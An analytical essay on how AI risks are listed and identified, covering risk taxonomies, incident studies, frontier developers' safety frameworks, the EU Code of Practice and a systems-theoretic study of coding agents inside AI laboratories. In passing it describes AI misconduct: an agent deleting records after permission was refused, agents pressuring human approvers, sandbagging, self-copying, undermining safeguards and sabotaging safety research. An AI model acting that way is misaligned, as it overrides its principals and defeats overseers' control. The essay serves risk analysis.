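The domain taxonomy is based on a list that a group at DeepMind, Google's AI company, wrote when language models did little besides produce text. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted the risks into six areas, based on workshops, earlier papers and the group's own expertise. Slattery and colleagues started from the group's 2022 version, partly because it was among the most cited and most comprehensive lists they had found.

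Even so, many risks did not fit the 2022 list, most commonly failures of the AI system itself, attacks on AI systems, and failures of competition and governance. The team added a seventh domain for the system's own failures, which is now the largest. A developer who used the 2022 list as a checklist would have found no heading for a model that pursues the wrong goal.

The American standards agency NIST wrote its list for organizations that build or use generative AI in any industry. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues) presents the list as a companion to the agency's voluntary general framework. The list names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions to manage them, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains. Other lists, such as the EU's list of systemic risks, are written for regulation.

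Slattery and colleagues checked how much of their taxonomy each document covers. The typical document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. NIST's list covers all seven domains but only 10 subdomains, and the coders put none of its risks under AI that pursues its own goals. They filed each risk under the one heading that fitted best, so a gap does not always mean that the document ignores the subject.

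Microsoft's list covers only AI agents. The company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, started with a failure mode and effects analysis of existing and expected agents, according to Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*. The first version of the list came out in April 2025. The team then spent a year attacking agents already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the results confirmed some of the team's predictions, refuted others and revealed failures it had not anticipated. The new version adds seven categories.

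Some of the seven only give a separate name to something that the first version had treated as part of a wider category. But agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen can be misled by what appears there, and the 2025 version had nothing comparable. The first version did list ways around human approval, which turned out to be the weakness that the testers exploited most consistently, for example by wearing people down with requests. Microsoft now recommends writing approval requests from the agent's actual commands, not from its own description of them. The STPA analysis of the database agent led to much the same control.

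### Sorting real incidents

Researchers can test these lists against reports of real incidents, which do not depend on what experts can imagine. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes taxonomies that classify why an incident happened from those that classify the harm it caused. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses one of the repository's two taxonomies for each purpose. In its guidance on the data, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asks users to keep reported incidents separate from predicted risks, which lets them compare the two.

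Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 incidents by hand for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They took the incidents from two public databases and kept only those in which generative AI was at fault. To classify the harms, they merged two earlier lists, one by the DeepMind group, and added categories from a study of privacy. Two of the researchers practiced on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and settled their disagreements in discussion. If a report did not establish whether anyone had suffered harm, they assumed that someone had. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake.

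The researchers identified 41 kinds of harm, and only one, "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the literature they had reviewed. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that their editors closed the online submission forms. Earlier authors had worried about how automation might affect human creativity in the long run, but apparently not about the immediate burden on people who have to read AI-written work.

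Finding only one new harm in 41 makes the earlier lists look more complete than they were, because the researchers combined several lists and revised the categories as they went along. Their starting list of causes was much less complete. It covered engineering failures, so they had to write new categories for failures in how people use AI, such as fraud or passing off AI work as human. At least one of these new categories applied to about 300 of the 499 incidents.

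In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) classified 869 incidents using the MIT domain taxonomy. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify each incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. They then compared the incidents with the 967 risks listed in the repository at the time and with the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany published models.

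Malicious use accounted for 22% of the incidents, 17% of the risks in the repository and 4% of those in the model cards. Misinformation accounted for 13%, 6% and 10%, respectively. Rao and colleagues describe these as blind spots among the experts, which seems too strong for the repository. An analyst can find fraud in a list that names it only once, so a low share of the entries does not make it a missed hazard. The criticism fits the developers better, since most of their risk sections contained no real information about risk and one of their entries read only "makes mistakes".

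Socioeconomic and environmental harms showed the opposite pattern, making up 18% of the repository's risks but 4% of the incidents. News reports favor sudden events, and both Rao's and Li's teams point out that slow harms rarely reach an incident database, so the gap doesn't show that the researchers were too worried. AI that pursues its own goals accounted for less than 1% of the incidents up to January 2025, so an alignment reviewer would have found very few relevant cases in the incident record.

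How many incidents did not fit? The shares for the seven domains add up to 100%, which leaves nothing over. That is weak evidence of a good fit, because the model had to pick the most suitable category for each incident, and some category is always the most suitable. Two other results from the study are more informative:

- When GPT-4o sorted the repository's own risks into the seven domains, it agreed with the human coders in 83% of cases. Rao and colleagues found that many of the disagreements were not clear errors, because the categories overlap. One risk concerned a perfect system that people use for something its creators did not intend. The human coders had filed it as a system failure and the model as misuse.
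- When the model sorted the developers' risks with DeepMind's taxonomy, which has no category for system failures, it put many of them under "representation and toxicity" for lack of anything better. That category came to over 62%. Its counterpart in the MIT taxonomy came to 44%, so nearly a fifth of the risks may have been in the wrong place.

Taxonomies of incident responses have the same problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) examined 9,705 incident records to see what people did after an AI system failed. The existing taxonomy had 23 subcategories of response, but classifying the responses required 32.

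### Broad categories and useful ones

The number of risks in the repository has more than doubled since the first version. The domain taxonomy has gained no new domains and only one subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. This is weak evidence that the categories are nearly complete, because they are very broad, and people can file a new hazard under an existing category without noticing that it is new. Microsoft made seven additions to its narrower taxonomy in 14 months.

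In one incident in Rao and colleagues' study, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. The taxonomy covers this under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", but a safety tester who read that heading before the accident would probably not have thought to check how the robot handles pressurized cans. Similarly, "AI pursuing its own goals" covers a database agent that deletes records after the engineer has refused permission, but a tester would not learn from that phrase to refuse permission and watch what happens.

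Describing risks in detail also has drawbacks. A tester can act on "the agent runs its query again after approval and deletes a longer list", but that description covers only one command in one system. A list that covered every use of a general-purpose model in this much detail would be endless, and much of it would soon be out of date.

Rao and colleagues suggest, as a minimum standard, that every entry state the situation in which the harm might occur. They criticize a developer's entry, "outputs realistic faces", because such outputs could lead to many different harms and the entry does not help anyone prevent them. STPA meets this standard by design, but the analyst has to work out the circumstances for a particular system.

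The two kinds of list therefore work best in sequence. Slattery and colleagues recommend going through the 24 subdomains in design reviews, which is a quick way to notice that nobody has considered, say, privacy. Microsoft calls its taxonomy a tool for thinking about threats and "not a compliance checklist". It wants developers to ask of each category whether the failure can happen in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. A team that goes through the subdomains but skips these questions will leave many hazards untested.

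### Does agreement between lists show that they are complete?

If two teams list a system's risks separately and produce nearly the same list, it seems reasonable to think that few are missing. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake, with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If most of the second catch is marked, the lake probably does not hold many other fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software. In that case, each inspector's findings count as one catch.

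Suppose team A lists 40 risks, team B lists 30, and 20 risks are on both lists. Team B found 20 of team A's 40 risks, which is half. If team B is equally good at finding the risks that team A missed, then its 30 risks are also half of all the risks there are, so the total is 60. In general:

estimated total = (risks on list A × risks on list B) / risks on both = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams know of 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different risks. The estimate implies that 10 more are missing from both lists.

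The calculation works only if the teams searched independently. It fails if, for example, team B reads team A's list before finishing its own and copies risks that it had not found itself.

| What team B does | List A | List B | On both | Estimated total | Known risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Copies 10 more risks from A | 40 | 40 | 30 | about 53 | 50 |
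| Copies everything else on A | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

In the second and third rows, nobody has discovered a new risk, and the same 10 are still missing. But copying lowers the estimate of missing risks from 10 to about 3, and then to zero, so the lists look complete.

People who write AI risk lists often borrow from each other. The repository's 74 documents include three papers by the DeepMind group. The domain taxonomy began as that group's list, and Li and colleagues also built on the group's work. This is sensible, because a new list should include what earlier authors found. But it makes agreement among dozens of documents much weaker evidence than agreement among dozens of independent searches.

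Even independent teams' lists can overlap too much, because some risks are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 90 risks. Fifteen are obvious, and both teams list them. The other 75 are obscure. Team A finds a third of these (25), team B finds a fifth (15), and by chance 5 are the same. The lists then have 40 and 30 entries with 20 in common, as before, and the formula again gives 60. This implies that both teams missed 10 risks, when they actually missed 40. Attention is also uneven in the repository, where 63% of the documents mention unfair discrimination and only 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting.

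Two real lists show roughly how large the error can be. In Slattery and colleagues' coverage table, the 2022 DeepMind list covers 13 subdomains, NIST's covers 10, and nine are on both. The formula estimates a total of 13 × 10 / 9, or about 14, which implies that the two lists miss almost nothing, since together they cover 14. The full taxonomy has 24 subdomains, and the 10 that neither list covers include AI that pursues its own goals and AI with dangerous capabilities. This is only a rough check, because subdomains are categories and not single risks, but the estimate is far too low, an error that would reassure a reviewer.

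The estimate can also come out too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how errors in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals that no one catches again, which inflates the count of a population. The same thing happens with risk lists when one risk appears under two names. If the analyst fails to recognize 5 of the 20 shared risks because the teams worded them differently, the estimate rises from 60 to 40 × 30 / 15 = 80. This is a real danger with AI risks. After software had removed duplicates from the developers' list, Rao and colleagues still had to cut it by hand from 3,588 risks to 2,863.

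Better matching and separate teams would reduce these errors, but they would not help with risks that nobody could have listed. The method assumes that every risk has some chance of appearing on each list. A risk has no such chance if nobody has imagined it and it comes from behavior no model has yet shown. No list included some of the surprising findings that researchers have since made about models. If there were a thousand unimagined risks of this kind, the two teams would still have lists of 40 and 30 with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 60.

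## How safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice identify risks

A frontier developer's own list of severe risks determines which dangers the developer tests for before releasing a model and which safeguards it has to prepare, whereas no one is obliged to act on the lists in the MIT repository. Developers publish their lists in policies called safety frameworks, which also describe what the developers will do when a model reaches set levels of capability. Since July 2025, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has also provided a procedure for drawing up such a list.

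### The EU procedure

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) is for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable models. The EU's AI Act calls a risk systemic if it is specific to the abilities of such models, could significantly affect the EU market or society, and can spread widely through the products that other companies build on them.

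A developer that follows the Code starts with an open-ended search:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could cause in five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples that range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. The developer draws on outside research, on what it knows about this model and similar ones, and on anything the EU's AI Office has told it.
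2. It analyzes each risk on the list. For example, it considers how fast the harm would spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and which abilities or tendencies of the model would produce it.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic and keeps them.

The developer must then add four risks, regardless of what it found in its search: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

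Suppose a developer worries that AI agents will overwhelm the courts with lawsuits, as AI-written stories overwhelmed the magazine editors in Li and colleagues' incident study. The risk belongs on the first list because it affects society as a whole. The analysis might show that it would spread quickly but courts could respond by limiting filings. The developer then has to decide whether the risk is specific to the most capable models. If a cheap model could write the lawsuits just as well, the developer can reasonably drop the risk. Outsiders may never learn that the developer considered it, because the developer reports on this work to the AI Office and the public sees at most a summary.

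For every risk that remains, the developer writes risk scenarios, which describe how the model could bring about the harm. These resemble the loss scenarios in STPA, but the Code leaves their number and level of detail to the developer's judgment and does not require deriving them from a diagram. The developer then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each risk is. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki explains that independent evaluators must also test the model unless the developer qualifies for an exemption, for instance because the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. If any risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process, which does not cover hazards the developer missed. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, this continues until every identified risk is acceptable.

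The chapter covers models, not the systems that other companies build with them, but developers should still take the surrounding software into account "as reasonably foreseeable". In the earlier example, an AI agent tidies a database that a company's billing software also reads, and the company could hardly expect the agent's developer to have foreseen that.

**Legal status.** As of late 2026, the Code is still voluntary. In a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the experts who led the drafting describe it as a tool for complying with the AI Act. The Act's obligations are binding and took effect for new models on August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The law firm Kennedys mentions transitional measures, mainly that models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google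 have signed the Code. Developers that have not signed, such as Meta, must show in another way that they meet the Act's obligations.

### What gets onto the companies' lists

The three companies had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and they continue to revise them.

| Framework | How a risk qualifies | Main entries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | It meets five published criteria | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
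| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | It is among the catastrophic risks the company gives priority | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A foreseeable path leads from a model's abilities to severe harm | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |

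#### OpenAI's five criteria

The most explicit test is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company makes a capability a "tracked category", which it measures before each major release, only if the risk is:

- plausible, meaning that someone can describe a chain of causes from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that OpenAI has or can build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
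- severe, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that there is no feasible way to repair it.

The threshold for severity is very high. The US military puts a single death or a loss of $10 million in its worst category, and OpenAI's dollar threshold is more than 10,000 times larger. Most of the hazards in OpenAI's own 2022 analysis of Codex would probably not qualify. The analysts rated bugs that lead to more bugs as a reason to stop operations, but programmers wrote plenty of insecure code before AI did, and the damage usually comes in small amounts.

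The second criterion is the strangest from an engineer's point of view. A HAZOP team writes a hazard down first and works out afterward how to check for it. Under OpenAI's rule, a risk that nobody knows how to measure cannot become a tracked category, however serious it may be. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list of "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track. There are five:

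- carrying out long plans without human direction;
- performing differently in tests than in real use, known as sandbagging;
- surviving and copying itself without help;
- undermining its own safeguards;
- helping to build nuclear or radiological weapons.

These entries have some practical effect. For example, if a model reaches a high level in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model itself being misaligned.

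OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the top level, "Critical". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

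#### Anthropic's threat models

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four threat models, each with a threshold of capability or use. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version, 3.4, as current on December 2.

Two of the thresholds concern weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) reports that it revised the second threshold in May 2026 to track the threat more closely.

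The third threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and hide what they do. Such a system could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic thinks this applies first to AI inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety. Anthropic assesses this threat by breaking it into specific risk pathways.

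The fourth is automated research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. The threat also covers energy, robotics and weapons development, where Anthropic says very fast progress could upset the balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it says is easier to assess and more urgent.

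Putting a risk on this list commits Anthropic to less than it used to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not, because it believes that a pause by one careful developer could let less careful ones set the pace.

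#### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. It calls this minimum a "critical capability level". For example, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it can give enough help with high-impact attacks to be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

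In April 2026 Google DeepMind added two "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons. The other covers a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Previously, the framework gave developers less reason to act on a moderate danger before it became severe.

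If a model reaches none of these levels, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable, reasoning that the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. This inference is sound only if the list of levels is complete. A model that was dangerous only in a way that no level covers would still pass.

### Four lists that resemble each other

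The companies' lists overlap a good deal with each other and with the Code's four specified risks. This overlap is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because the teams read each other's work, as when team B copies from team A in the capture-recapture example. OpenAI says that Meta's framework helped to inform its five criteria, Google DeepMind cites the frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the EU's rules and for California's law on frontier AI.

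OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. It provides a small test of the Code's open-ended search for risks. The process it describes could have added any number of risks to the four that the Code requires, but the published list contains only those four. OpenAI may have considered others and rejected them for good reasons, but the document doesn't name any.

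### One risk under four documents

Harmful manipulation has moved on and off these lists within little more than a year, which shows how much the lists depend on their rules for inclusion. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. The Code made harmful manipulation a compulsory entry in July. Google DeepMind added it to its own framework in September, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported, and it appeared in OpenAI's governance framework in May 2026.

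| Document | On the list? | Assessment before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | No | None under this framework |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes | Still at an early stage; OpenAI prefers monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Yes, as "exploratory" | Tests against a critical capability level |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Not as misuse by people | None as a separate threat |

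A political group could use a model to hold private conversations with hundreds of thousands of voters and talk them out of voting. This scheme meets OpenAI's first criterion, because the chain of causes is easy to describe, and the second, because researchers can measure people's beliefs before and after they talk to a model. It may also be net new. A phone bank could have made the calls in 2021, but at a much higher cost, and OpenAI takes cost into account. The persuasion would take weeks, but a country cannot easily rerun an election, so it is debatable whether the harm is irremediable.

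Persuasion fails on severity because a distorted election causes no deaths and has no obvious price in dollars. OpenAI cites its definition of severe harm as the reason for dropping persuasion, and adds that many of the problems need societal solutions. It still bans using its products to manipulate political views, and investigates influence campaigns. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories.

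The Code gives the opposite result because it starts from different losses. Its five areas include fundamental rights and society as a whole, so harm to a democratic process counts even if it injures nobody. In an ordinary hazard analysis, the team and its client settle such differences first, when they define unacceptable losses. With frontier AI, each company decides for itself which losses count, and that decision can exclude a hazard before anyone has estimated its likelihood.

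Google DeepMind's level describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so add harm on a severe scale. The election example would fit if the expected harm were large enough. The company told Axios that it had developed a set of tests for this capability, including studies with human participants. It also notes that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, the slow pace would be a reason not to track the risk, whereas Google DeepMind uses it only as a reason not to require the most expensive security for the model.

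The group's campaign is not one of the four threats in Anthropic's policy. The company leaves such misuse to its usage policy and its research on social impacts. But if Claude misled Anthropic's own staff to sabotage safety research, that would fall under misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Whether a model's ability to manipulate people is relevant to the policy therefore depends on who is using it.

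### Listed but not tested

OpenAI's governance framework has tables of risk tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier can do. The section on manipulation has no table. OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability for the other three risks but is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may be a better defense against manipulation than testing before release.

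This argument is partly right, because an influence campaign needs accounts, an audience and repeated activity, which a laboratory test of a model's persuasiveness would not show. But monitoring starts only after people have begun to use the model, and it will miss conversations that OpenAI cannot see. A test could at least show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one. The Code's signatories have also committed to estimating the likelihood and severity of every systemic risk. OpenAI has not yet done this for manipulation, which a regulator put on the list and which remains untested.

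The two OpenAI documents also define severe risk differently. The newer governance framework counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the older framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. An accident that killed 200 people would meet only the newer definition. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer one as an application of it to specific legal duties.

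OpenAI and Google DeepMind both list cyberattacks as a risk, but Anthropic's four threat models do not include them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. The omission became harder to defend after OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, a level it associates with catastrophe through attacks on military or industrial systems.

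### The case for a short list

The companies have a serious argument for leaving some risks out of their frameworks. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on its highest-priority catastrophic risks rather than expand to cover every obligation. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its most rigorous governance for the most critical threats. All three say that other teams and policies handle lesser harms.

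Experience from chemical plants supports this up to a point. The HAZOP that produced 436 actions still missed the valve that contributed to a fire, and a team with hundreds of items to work through has less time for each. Good tests are also expensive. A study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work needs participants, a laboratory and specialists to judge the results. A developer that had to run a comparable test for each of the repository's 1,725 risks would either never release a model or do all the tests badly.

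This is a good reason to test only a few risks in depth, but it does little to justify leaving the others unlisted, since listing a hazard and explaining why it wasn't pursued takes perhaps a paragraph. OpenAI's framework does this for persuasion and nuclear weapons, so outsiders can argue about those decisions. They can't argue about a risk that a company never considered, or considered and dropped without saying so.

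A short list of capabilities also works only if the other policies cover the hazards it leaves out. A hazard could be too small for the safety framework and too unusual for the usage policy. Engineers would want to know who is responsible for such a hazard, and they can't learn that from the list.

### Do the companies have a method?

Simon Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, made the more basic criticism that frontier companies did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. They relied instead on workshops and discussions among experts. Such discussions can be very good, but an outsider cannot repeat them or tell which questions nobody raised.

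The 2026 documents address part of this criticism. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that states its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Its February report has an appendix on those criteria. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, goes further and includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a claim in its argument about misalignment. This is useful because critics can challenge an explicit claim more easily than an unstated assumption.

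Google DeepMind names the sources it uses to identify risks, which include internal lists of risks, its own experts, outside research and the characteristics of its models. It says it continues to look for new areas of risk. OpenAI refers to "a variety of structured processes" and to consultation with academics, industry groups and governments, but does not explain how the processes work.

None of this is a method of the kind Mylius had in mind. OpenAI's five criteria, and Anthropic's, help a team decide whether to keep a risk that somebody has already thought of. By contrast, HAZOP's guide words and STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action make the team consider possibilities that had not occurred to it. The published frameworks now include better explanations of why a risk is on the list, but they still don't describe how the companies look for risks that are missing from it. The Code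 has the same gap. Its first step is for developers to compile a list of risks, and it covers where to look for information but not how to compile the list.

The companies may do more in private than they publish. A stated method would not guarantee a complete list of risks, as the fertilizer plant's HAZOP showed. The main advantage of stating the method is that other people can repeat the search and see where it would fail.

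### What reformers propose

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, reviews ten techniques from other safety-critical industries that AI companies could use. Three of them are for identifying risks.

- In a scenario analysis, a team imagines several different futures and works out what could go wrong in each. This helps with risks that depend on how people will use a model, which is hard to read off the model itself.
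- In the fishbone method, the team writes an unwanted outcome at the head of a drawing of a fish's skeleton and puts groups of possible causes on the bones. If the outcome is that customer records vanish, the bones might be the agent's training, its instructions, its permissions and the people who approve its work. An empty bone shows where the team has not yet thought.
- Taxonomies, such as those in the MIT repository, serve as a reminder of what other people have found.

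Five more techniques, including STPA, are for analyzing risks a team has already identified, although STPA also identifies new ones. The remaining two, checklists and risk matrices, help evaluate risks. Koessler and Schuett admit that all this will be obvious to professional risk managers and will not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI, but they argue that companies should not skip it.

All three identification techniques depend on what the participants can imagine. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) adds a way to learn from the model itself. The developer first reviews the risks already named in the literature and justifies any it excludes. It then conducts open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of harms to look for. An ordinary capability test might measure whether the model can help make a known toxin, whereas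 these testers might give it tools and a long task, then study anything unexpected that it does. If they find a new danger, the developer works out step by step how it could lead to harm and adds it to the risks it measures.

The best evidence here that open-ended testing can work comes from Microsoft, which spent a year attacking AI agents in use and found failures that its team's earlier analysis had not anticipated. But testers can notice only what a model does in front of them in the time they have, so they may miss a harm that takes months to develop.

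The companies' frameworks mention red teaming, but mostly for other purposes. OpenAI uses it to check whether a model has reached a threshold already on its list. Google DeepMind uses it to test safeguards, and Anthropic uses it to find ways around its safeguards and to test its methods for auditing models. OpenAI's first framework, a 2023 beta, came closer to the reformers' idea. It included a separate effort to look for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version no longer lists that search among its four main elements.

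In its 2025 ratings of companies' safety frameworks, SaferAI, the organization that Campos founded, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Each score combines risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already found among the twelve. Nearly all the companies lacked a systematic way to identify unknown risks.

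The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels, so they are out of date in places. Campos, one of the raters, also helped design the framework, so the ratings partly measure how closely the companies follow it. The raters read published policies, so they give no credit for good work that a company doesn't publish. The finding about unknown risks still fits the 2026 documents, in which the companies explain their thresholds at length but their search for new risks in a few sentences.

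## Safety-engineering methods applied to coding agents inside an AI laboratory

Frontier developers do not publish a structured method for finding risks they haven't thought of, but outsiders can apply one to the developers' published documents. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried three methods on an AI laboratory that uses its own agents to write code. Such agents may be able to change the software that trains and tests later models, so a weakness in the laboratory's supervision could let the agents damage the checks meant to reveal that weakness.

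The researchers define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, undo or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. If a harmful change will take effect this afternoon and the staff cannot stop it until tomorrow, they have lost control, whether or not the agent intended harm.

Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real laboratory, so they put together a generic one from documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Californian and EU law, and research on supervising agents. They assumed that this laboratory already monitors its agents, runs at least some of them in sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what a program can reach), has people review code before it joins the shared codebase, and investigates incidents. They then looked for what could still go wrong despite these safeguards.

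### Why the researchers set other methods aside

A fault tree traces an accident back to failures of individual parts and usually to some triggering event. People may lose control of an AI agent without either. Suppose a laboratory's reviewers skim slightly more of the code each month. Nothing breaks, and no single event marks the start of the problem. The researchers rejected fault trees for this reason, along with two related methods, event trees and bow-tie diagrams. An event tree follows one initial event forward through the ways the safeguards might respond, and a bow-tie diagram puts an event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other.

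They also chose not to use FMEA, which is less suited to hazards that come from interactions between components. HAZOP assumes a clear design intent and does not account for a component that works against the people in charge of it.

Numerical risk models fared worst. SaferAI, where one of the researchers works, has used them for cyberattacks. The analyst divides an attack into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines the estimates. This is feasible for cyberattacks because analysts have a standard catalog of attack steps and decades of data. For loss of control, they have no agreed list of steps, no past catastrophe to count, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to misbehave. The uncertainty also multiplies across steps. If a pathway has five independent steps and the analyst can only place each probability between 1% and 10%, the combined probability lies between 1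 in 10 billion and 1 in 100,000.

The researchers therefore did not rate any hazard's severity or probability. They argue that ratings based on public documents would look more precise than they are. That seems right, but it means the exercise cannot show that a laboratory has misrated a hazard, though it can find missed ones.

### Reading published policies as a design document

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which C. H. Fleming presented in a 2015 MIT thesis, is for systems that do not yet have a detailed design. The analyst starts from a "concept of operations", a document that describes who will run the system, which commands each person or machine may give, and what feedback they receive. The analyst then checks whether each loop of command and feedback is complete, whether someone is responsible for every safety task, and whether the people and machines in charge coordinate.

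AI laboratories do not publish a concept of operations. Carlucci and colleagues wrote one by combining what the companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards (the reports that accompany new models) say about supervision, and adding what the law requires. They then turned it into a table with 21 rows, one for each command. Where the sources did not name the person in charge or the feedback, the researchers wrote "absent" and did not guess. They made an exception for practices so universal in the industry that nobody would bother to mention them. These rows are adapted from their table:

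| Who acts | What they do | What tells them how it is going |
|---|---|---|
| Staff code reviewers | Approve or reject a change before it joins the shared code | The change itself, an AI reviewer's comments and test results |
| Executive safety officer | Allow staff to use a model temporarily before its audit is complete | Absent |
| Absent | Pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model if confidence in it drops | Absent |

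In a second pass, the researchers compared the requirements derived from the table with other evidence, such as academic research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts. They marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. The laboratory would have to disclose more information before an outsider could check the requirements marked unknown.

The first pass produced about 50 findings. The public record covers everyday enforcement quite well, and most of the findings there concern quantities, for example whether a review that comes 30 minutes after an agent has finished is fast enough. The record is much thinner on who is in charge. Four actions have no named person or team responsible for them:

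- keeping the policy on what a model may access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model's use when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

A company may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly, so Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that nobody does them. For the regulatory reports, the missing name may be only a gap in the paperwork. The lack of a named person with authority to pause a model is more worrying, because staff would need to know who that is before an emergency starts.

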